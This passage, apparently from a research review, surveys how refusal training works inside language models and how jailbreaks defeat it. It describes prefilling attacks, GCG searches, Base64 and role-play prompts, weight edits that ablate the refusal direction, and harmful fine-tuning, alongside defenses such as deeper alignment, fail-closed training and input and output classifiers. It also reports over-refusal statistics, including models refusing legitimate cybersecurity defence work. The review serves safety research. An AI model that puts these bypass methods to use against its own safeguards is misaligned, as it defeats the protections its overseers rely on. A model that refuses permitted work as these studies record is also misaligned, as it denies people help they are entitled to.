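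or 4.9 points. The gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about one time in eight, even before allowing for differences between training runs. Strong steering was also the setting that damaged the 4chan model more, so in some cases the attack may have failed because the model could no longer write a coherent answer. Taken alone, the test is weak evidence that toxic pretraining data makes jailbreaks harder.

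### How long refusals last

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and found a disadvantage in clean data. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on differently treated versions of the same text. They then gave the models the same post-training, including refusal training, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. The models' results differed only when the researchers further fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems and repeated the requests.

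| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of documents scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on documents scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts | 20.0% |

Each of the last three rows adds material to the row before. The rewritten documents keep the facts but put them in a careful context. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The refusals are dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite explanation of why the answer is no. A model then turned these dialogues into educational articles to make the moral education texts. (Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but by their own figures it is the smallest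 of the three steps.)

These figures measure how well refusals survive further training. They do not measure resistance to jailbreak prompts, because the researchers sent the harmful requests without any disguise. The result matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since a customer could weaken the refusals without meaning to.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model which has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% could also come from training on a narrower corpus, since keeping only the safest documents removes a lot of mildly sensitive text, such as history and news. None of the five versions removes the same amount of text at random, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

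Rewriting is possible even with very abusive text. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrote 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board. The paper reports that the rewritten pairs scored as less toxic than conversations the same model had written from scratch. These scores don't measure the robustness of a model trained on the rewritten text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, also tested jailbreak prompts in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They again used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. Each model was trained only on safe text until the researchers introduced the rewritten text, refusals and other additions, which they did from the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text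 was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt. After post-training, the models that had received the additions after 20% or 60% of the tokens resisted GCG attacks best.

This experiment gives more direct evidence about jailbreaks than the earlier ablation. It supports adding carefully framed harmful material to a safe corpus, but because none of the four schedules used raw web text, it does not show that a filtered model is easier to jailbreak than an unfiltered one. The safe-only model also scored 6.0% on a general knowledge quiz, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the additions from the start, so the rewritten text probably supplied facts that the safe text lacked.

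The experiment also complicates the mechanism that Li and colleagues proposed. A probe could separate safe from harmful text more easily in models that received the additions earlier. Yet with ordinary generation, the model that received them from the start was not the most robust. It did best only with SafeBeam, a generation method that drops any continuation after which the model is likely to produce a special tag. Sam and colleagues had scattered this tag through harmful passages in pretraining. A clear internal concept of harm may help mainly when a safeguard uses it at deployment, as steering and SafeBeam do.

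### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to contradict the earlier biology experiments, in which filtering made models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues investigated by attacking two instruction-trained models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both models on 3,900 pairs of harmful requests and answers, then used a judge model to score the responses to 250 other requests.

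The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks and much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of harmful requests with answers. Both models were fairly resistant to GCG and to direct changes to their activations, so filtering made little difference against those attacks. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, worked well on both. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to much larger models.

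They suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents. If a model was never trained on text about how a certain virus spreads between mammals, it can't supply the details, even if it complies with the request. Propensities such as rudeness or compliance don't require precise information, because a model can form an insult from ordinary words and learn to follow instructions from harmless examples. On this hypothesis, filtering can be a durable safeguard against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted propensities.

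The hypothesis concerns how long the effect lasts under attack. In ordinary use, training data clearly does influence a model's propensities, as Longpre and colleagues found. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides another example, using a method that estimates how much individual training tokens contribute to toxic behaviour and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in uncensored models, and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO. In contrast to the 4chan experiment, this shows that reducing the influence of toxic text can work better than correcting the model afterwards. However, the figures measure toxicity and are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

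If filtering removes knowledge but not the tendency to comply, a developer will still want to train the filtered model to refuse. Otherwise, a model that knows nothing about weapons could give a confident but wrong answer to a question about them. Rathi and Radford checked whether refusal training still works on filtered models, using the models they had pretrained on data with medical text removed. They trained each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested it on new examples of both.

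The outcome depended on the filtering method. Models trained with token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Models trained with loss masking, which leaves those tokens visible, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so they had not learned which requests to refuse.

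Rathi and Radford think that token removal makes refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Document filtering probably blurs this difference because it leaves some medical words in other documents. The explanation partly fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, since a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still learn a propensity to refuse questions about it. If the explanation is right, the result probably won't carry over to toxicity, because toxic sentences consist mostly of words that are common in harmless contexts and so would be familiar to the model.

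Probes could separate medical from other text in the filtered models, but they had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out virology might therefore be able to train a model to refuse the whole subject, but find it harder to make exceptions for harmless questions about vaccines. The experiment tested only ordinary requests, so it is unclear whether the extra refusals would survive a jailbreak.

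### Facts that imply other facts

Filtering can also fail to keep knowledge out of a model if the model can infer it from the remaining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Some sentences in the training data went from drug to effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Others went from effect to drug, stating that heart failure can be caused by drug B. The researchers counted effect-to-drug sentences as harmful when the effect was dangerous, because they could tell someone how to hurt another person. They counted warnings about side effects as safe.

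Researchers removed all the harmful sentences from the training data and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest, but it still learned to give harmful answers. A prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, succeeded on 30.6% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the success rate was 43.2%. The model had apparently inferred the harmful statements by reversing the safe ones. When the researchers removed every mention of a dangerous effect, both rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

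Under the hypothesis, filtering can suppress exact knowledge, such as the missing fact in this experiment. The hypothesis therefore needs to require that the filter also remove the text from which a model could infer the fact. In real subjects, this could mean removing a great deal of ordinary science, and more capable models will probably be able to infer more from what is left.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose adding safety reflections to the pretraining data instead of relying on removal. They split each document into stretches of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "safe" or "unsafe". They inserted the label after each stretch, along with a category of harm if it was unsafe. They also ended the text after an unsafe label, so that the model would learn to stop. They added the same kind of labels to the answers used in post-training.

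The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. To measure how much the change to pretraining contributed, the researchers added reflections at one stage, at both, or at neither. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, according to a judge.

| Stage with safety reflections | Prefilling attack | GCG attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 35.7% |
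| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Reflections in pretraining alone gave no protection, and compliance under GCG was higher than in the model without any. The reflections helped only when post-training used the same format. In the 4chan experiment, the change to the pretraining data also made the model worse until a later correction made use of it.

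The protection also depends on who controls the model. Under adversarial fine-tuning, 7% of harmful requests succeeded when the provider mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into the customer's data and made the model begin each answer with a reflection. Without those two measures, 79.5% succeeded. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out both measures, so safety reflections do not solve the problem of fine-tuning attacks on such models.

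Li, Tang and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*. It was vulnerable to both prefilling and GCG, although it was trained on filtered and rewritten text. It was also more prone to over-refusal, answering 88.7% of a set of harmless requests helpfully, against 93.7% for an ordinary model and 96.0% for the one with safety reflections. For example, it refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare because this would be culturally inappropriate. The comparison is not controlled, since SafeLM was trained on six times as much text as the other two models. Still, the result conflicts with Maini and colleagues' finding that their method caused no extra over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

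### A test at larger scale

A decisive experiment would compare versions of one large model that differ only in their pretraining data, with each trained on the same number of tokens. The baseline would train on the raw corpus. Another version would train on a corpus with toxic and harmful documents replaced by harmless text of a similar style, such as polite forum threads in place of abusive ones. Matching the style matters because the 4chan text in the experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues added both abuse and informal conversation, and either could have caused the result. A version with rewritten documents would test whether framing helps more than removal, and a version without dangerous technical knowledge would test the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues.

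All versions would then get the same refusal training and face the same adaptive attackers. The judge should score willingness and accuracy separately. If the hypothesis is right, successful attacks would make both models willing to answer, but the model without technical knowledge would give useless answers, while the model without toxic text would give correct ones.

The test would also need more harmful requests and more training runs than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 46% and 38.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 680 requests per model instead of 200. They would need several training runs for each version of the corpus because two models can differ by chance even when their data is the same.

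Finally, the experiment should vary the share of toxic text separately from its total amount. The models with 10% 4chan text were trained on roughly two billion tokens of it. Reflection AI reports that it pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, and a filter that left 0.01% of such a corpus toxic would leave about as much toxic text. Nobody knows whether the share or the amount determines how clearly a model represents toxicity. If it is the amount, a large model could learn the concept from what an ordinary filter misses, and the disadvantage of clean data seen in small models might disappear at that scale.

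## How refusal training works inside a model and why jailbreaks defeat it

A model that lacks some dangerous knowledge may still comply with harmful requests, so developers also train it to refuse. This works well on plain requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model that Meta had trained to refuse, and it complied with almost none of them. But when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave harmful help in 42.1% of cases.

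Five tokens are too few to teach a model how to do anything dangerous, so Llama already had the knowledge. Refusal training had only made the model unlikely to start an answer that used it.

### Which weights carry refusals

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) transplanted weights between models to find where refusals arise. They used two pairs of open models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. The researchers copied parts of the safety-trained model into the other. The two main kinds of component in a language model are attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

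For one pair, the team assembled sets of 30 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model refused. Copying its feed-forward weights into the other model brought back 17 to 27 refusals per set, while copying its attention weights brought back only 2 to 10. The most useful block of feed-forward weights was in layers 8 to 11 for both pairs.

The feed-forward transplant also made the first model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts. The second pair showed no such effect, though the researchers tested it on only five harmless prompts. In at least one model, the same group of weights produces both useful and mistaken refusals, which makes it hard to keep the useful ones without the mistaken ones.

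### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found it with a simple subtraction. Let $H$ be a set of harmful instructions, $B$ a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ the model's activation at some layer just after it has read the instruction $x$. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

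$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The researchers used 128 instructions of each kind. They calculated $r$ at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the version that controlled refusals best on other instructions.

They tested the direction in two ways. Adding $r$ to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablation should stop it refusing harmful ones, by removing whatever part of each activation lies along the direction. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, ablation replaces $h$ with

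$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}.$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 2)$, removing the component of $h$ along $\hat{r}$ leaves $(0, 2)$. Both tests, removing the direction and adding it, worked on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

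An attacker who has the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing them, without further training or examples of harmful answers. After this edit, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, complied with 79.2% of 159 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B complied with 22.6% when it had its usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. Without the system prompt, which anyone running the model can leave out, it complied with 79.9%.

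This account also predicts that a prompt, whatever its wording, will prevent a refusal if it stops the activations from pointing along $r$. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared six jailbreak methods, including role-play templates, scrambled text and automated searches. All six weakened the model's activation along the refusal direction by up to 83%.

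Later work found more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, such as declining to help with a crime or to answer a question too vague to understand. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons, such as vagueness.

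However, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, so a developer who strengthens refusals this way also gets more over-refusal. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased its refusals. Having several directions doesn't provide a backup either, since Coalson and Hong could disable refusals in four models by ablating just one direction.

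### The first few words of an answer

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they made the base model, which had no refusal training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal training could succeed by changing little more than the opening.

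Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the base and safety-trained models at each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

Suppose $a$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, with first token $a_1$ and remaining tokens $a_{>1}$. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

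$$P(a \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \times P(a_{>1} \mid x, a_1).$$

If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model gives this answer less than once in a thousand attempts. Once an attacker gets the first token in place, the probability of the answer rises to 0.9.

The usual training methods do little to reduce the second factor. The example answers people write don't start helping with a crime and then switch to a refusal mid-sentence. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening and gets little training in recovering from one.

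Shallow alignment should be vulnerable to any attack that changes how the answer begins. Prefilling does this directly, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model. GCG runs an automated search, usually for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, and it succeeded on 36.5% of the harmful instructions. An attacker can also sample many answers at unusual settings until one starts without a refusal, which worked on 54.9% of the instructions.

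### How fine-tuning removes refusals

Shallow alignment also helps explain why refusals disappear so quickly under further training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six weight updates, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The updates changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of each answer, where its errors were largest because it had given compliant openings very low probabilities.

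Harmless data can have a similar effect. Training the model to summarise conversations raised its compliance with harmful requests to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and training on school mathematics to only 3.3%. The same three datasets barely affected Gemma, an open model from Google, so the danger depends on both the model and the data.

Answers in an ordinary dataset go straight to the task, so a model trained to imitate them may stop opening with refusals. Training on a set of conversation summaries, for example, doesn't require the model to forget any chemistry. By contrast, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues kept their low biology scores after training on Wikipedia because they had no dangerous knowledge that refusals had been keeping out of their answers.

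To test the explanation, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure to strongly limit changes to the first five output tokens and weakly limit changes to later tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the rate was 3.2%, and the quality score of the summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on its own servers could use this method, but the method can't protect an open-weight model.

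### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The attacks described so far need an automated search or control of the weights, the sampling settings or the start of the answer. People have also broken refusals using only an ordinary chat window. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced these attacks to two features of model training.

The first, competing objectives, arises because training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text naturally, as well as for being safe. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other objectives. For example, the prompt can give a harmless-looking instruction to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, or to avoid words that refusals normally contain. If the model obeys, it has already started an answer in which a refusal would be out of place. This exploits the same shallow alignment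 described earlier, but here the attacker gets the model to write the opening itself.

Wei and colleagues checked that these instructions were responsible. When they replaced the enthusiastic opening with a simple greeting, the attack no longer produced the harmful answers it had before. When they reversed the wording rules to encourage apologies, the attack failed on every request.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A large model may learn from examples on the web to read Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. If its refusal training contained only plain requests, it may understand a harmful request in Base64 and answer it without caution. For the same reason, models should also be vulnerable to requests that use rare languages, unusual output formats or words split into pieces.

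Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They also worked on all 32 prompts from the developers' own red-teaming. The researchers counted any on-topic reply as a success without checking its accuracy, so the results measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how useful their answers were.

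Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, whatever the model's size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of disguise and refusal training has to cover them all. Developers have since trained against many known disguises, but there are many more combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests such combinations, using techniques that a model can resist individually.

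### Three training methods on three models

If the way developers train refusals causes these weaknesses, a different method might reduce them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second also trained the model to write out its reasoning about whether a request was harmful before deciding how to respond. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

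The researchers tested each model on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell below gives the jailbreak success rate and then the over-refusal rate, in percent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
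| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

A model can refuse far more often without becoming much more resistant to jailbreaks. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's over-refusal by 53.6 percentage points, so that it refused most of the harmless requests. Jailbreak success fell by only 7.7 points, and nearly half of the jailbreaks still worked. In all three model families, supervised fine-tuning produced the most over-refusal, yet preference optimisation was much better at stopping jailbreaks.

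The two tests mismatch wording and intent in opposite ways, which probably explains much of this. XSTest uses alarming words in harmless requests, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program, while many jailbreaks present a harmful request in innocent language. A model that has learned to react to alarming words will do badly on both.

The advantage of preference optimisation is less certain than the table suggests, because the ORPO models were trained on different data. The other two methods used the same 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from the same source as the safety prompts. Some of the improvement may come from those prompts. The ORPO version of Llama also scored only 28.5% on 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, compared with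 35.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 25% for guessing. A model that struggles with ordinary questions may also fail to carry out some jailbreak requests.

The results also depend on the type of attack. Reasoning made little difference on the 2,000 jailbreaks, but it cut the attack success rate against Llama from 34.3% to 6.7% on a second set of 420 prompts, which used simpler attacks such as role play and text with the vowels removed. Supervised fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role play and similar changes of framing, while Qwen's main weakness was encoded text. These weaknesses roughly match the two causes that Wei and colleagues described.

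### Training refusals deeper into the answer

The most direct way to fix shallow alignment is to train a model to recover after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which the answer begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful help and then abruptly switches to a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded, across the 330 harmful instructions, before and after this fine-tuning.

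| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general helpfulness score fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test did not focus on harmless requests that look dangerous. When Coalson and Hong retested the method on 50 such requests from XSTest, Llama-3-8B answered 26% of them, down from 98% before the training. On Gemma-2-9B, the method did not increase over-refusal, but it also stopped few attacks. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still weaken the deeper refusals.

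### Spreading refusal over several pathways

Coalson and Hong call current refusal mechanisms "fail-open" because the loss of one part can make the model comply with harmful requests. They propose "fail-closed" training, which aims to make refusals survive the loss of any one mechanism. Their method finds the model's refusal direction, ablates it, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds the new direction the model relies on, ablates both, and trains again. After ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse.

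In the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. The researchers also trained a comparison version, ablating only the latest direction in each round. Ablating all ten of that version's directions raised the rate to 97%, so it had learned several directions but still depended on them together. The six jailbreaks weakened the fail-closed model's directions by different amounts, and no jailbreak suppressed all of them.

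Averaged over five models and the six jailbreaks, the method reduced the attack success rate from 28.4% to 1.6%. In tests with harmless requests, the fail-closed models answered about 97% of ordinary instructions and about 80% of the XSTest requests, for a combined average of 88.5%. Before training, the models answered about 92% of the XSTest requests. Training also included the other 200 XSTest prompts, so the models may refuse unfamiliar harmless requests of this kind more often.

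### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model by attacking it repeatedly. Each round has two steps: an automated search finds prompts that break the current model, and training then makes the model refuse them. In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\tilde{x}} P_\theta(\text{harmful help} \mid \tilde{x})\right],$$

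where $x$ is a harmful request and $\tilde{x}$ is any disguised version that the attacker can construct.

The second step often uses a fixed refusal as the target, which can bring shallow alignment back. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) examined a version of Qwen hardened with distributional adversarial training, a leading earlier method. Of 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were the same sentence. When an answer began with eight tokens of a compliant opening, the model no longer refused directly and usually produced broken text.

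In self-distillation, a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. The model being trained, the student, receives a disguised request and generates an answer. The frozen copy, the teacher, receives the original, undisguised request followed by the student's answer so far, and calculates its own probabilities for the next token. If the student has started to help, the teacher often gives high probability to words that turn the answer back towards a refusal. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the answer, so the student learns to recover from openings it actually produces under attack.

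Let $w$ be such an opening, and let $r_S(w)$ and $r_T(w)$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher eventually refuse after it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that

$$|r_S(w) - r_T(w)| \le \sqrt{K(w)/2},$$

where $K(w)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' possible continuations differ. If the teacher recovers 95% of the time and $K(w)$ is 0.02, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. The training procedure only approximates this divergence, so the result explains why the method should work without guaranteeing that it does. It also gives no protection if the teacher itself fails to recover.

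The researchers counted a harmful request as broken if any of several attacks succeeded on it. The table shows the results for 100 harmful requests and the share of XSTest requests that each model answered.

| Model and training | Harmful requests broken | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 44% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
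| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
| Earlier adversarial training | 47% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

Self-distillation gave the best protection but made Qwen refuse more than two-thirds of the harmless requests. Ordinary ability tests would miss this problem, since Qwen's score on general knowledge questions fell by less than one percentage point. The evaluation used different harmful requests from the training but the same kinds of attack, so it provides little evidence about resistance to new kinds.

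The 8% for self-distillation can't be compared with the 1.6% for fail-closed training. Both teams also tested latent adversarial training, an older method that disturbs a model's activations during training, on Llama-3-8B. Coalson and Hong measured an average attack success rate of 2.0%, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues succeeded on 96% of requests. Part of the gap arises because the first study averaged over attacks and the second counted a request if any attack succeeded. But the results also differ for PAIR, an attack used in both studies in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt. It succeeded 5.5% of the time in the first study and 56% in the second. These figures can therefore depend more on the strength of the attacker than on the choice of defence.

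### Reasoning about a written policy

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives them a better chance of recognising a disguised request. In deliberative alignment, a developer trains the model on examples of recalling a written safety policy and applying it to the request, then uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers. OpenAI used this method for its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B.

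Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether models' written reasoning affects whether they refuse. They gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to GPT-OSS-20B and three models that had learned to reason by imitating larger ones. For each prompt they generated up to five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning, so the models had not always decided whether to refuse before they began to reason.

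For some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determined whether one of the imitating models complied. An opening that treated the harmful question as a problem to work out led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1, while one with nearly the same meaning that described the question as someone else's request led to a score of 0. In these cases, the shallow decision had moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning, which anyone who controls the model can prefill. The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

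Attacking the models by ablating their refusal directions also worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It made all four models more compliant, but typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. This suggests that reasoning makes refusals harder to remove cleanly. It is weaker evidence that the written policy has this effect, because GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other models in size and training, and the experiment did not include a version of it without the policy.

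### When models refuse to help defenders

Over-refusal can weaken security because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Counting vague answers that left out useful detail as refusals, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

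The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. These were mostly different requests, so part of the gap may reflect the tasks themselves. More surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were defenders or had authorisation, but only 13.7% of the same requests after the researchers rewrote them without that information.

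Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. A model that believed every such claim would be easy to fool. Text in a prompt can't prove who wrote it, so refusal training alone can't reliably teach a model to tell real researchers from impostors.

Refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, while a company's security team may have to use an approved product. Refusals can still slow attackers if the restricted model is much better than the open ones, so the balance depends on the size of that gap. The study doesn't measure how much the refusals harmed anyone's defence, and a student who was refused could often rephrase the question.

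Newer models have similar problems. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says that increasingly restrictive models hamper the response to ongoing attacks. Testers have begun to measure wrongful refusals and harmful answers together. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging refusals by the setting in which an agent works, because a technique that is legitimate in testing can be a crime elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and maintaining refusals under attack.

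Some security professionals have changed tools. According to the Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, 2026), the security company Crowdfense searches for vulnerabilities with models it runs on its own machines, partly to keep its discoveries secret. The head of another firm, RemoteThreat, says refusals are pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models.

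Anthropic and OpenAI now offer programmes that check a specialist's identity and then give access to models with fewer automatic refusals. Permission then depends on the identity check rather than on claims in the prompt, which anyone can fake. The models may still be inconsistent, however. InternetUA reports industry complaints that, even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

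## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A classifier doesn't have to write an answer, so a developer can train it only to recognise harmful exchanges. It can also block an answer after a jailbreak has worked on the main model. Anthropic compared refusal training with classifiers on a sample of prompts from one of its red-teaming programmes. Refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. A classifier on the prompts lowered it to 2%, and adding a second one on the answers lowered it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the testers had heavily reworded their questions to get past the classifiers. Someone attacking refusal training alone would not need to reword questions so heavily, and would probably succeed more than 14% of the time.

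### From written rules to a stopped answer

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers method in January 2025. The method starts from a written set of rules called a constitution. Some rules describe content to block, such as advice on obtaining restricted chemicals, and others describe content to allow, such as high-school chemistry. Without the rules on allowed content, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

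A helpful-only model, one without refusal training, then wrote prompts for every category and answered them. Anthropic translated and paraphrased these examples and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. Outside contractors supplied harmless material. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate a new training set.

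Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier checks the whole prompt, and Anthropic also trained it to block attempts to agree on a code for the answer. After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users read the answer as the model writes it instead of waiting for a check at the end.

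Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the output classifier's estimates after four successive tokens would be 0.02, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.30. The system stops at the third token, regardless of the lower fourth estimate. The highest estimate so far decides the outcome, so Anthropic gradually changed the training to score the classifier on that maximum instead of on each estimate separately.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

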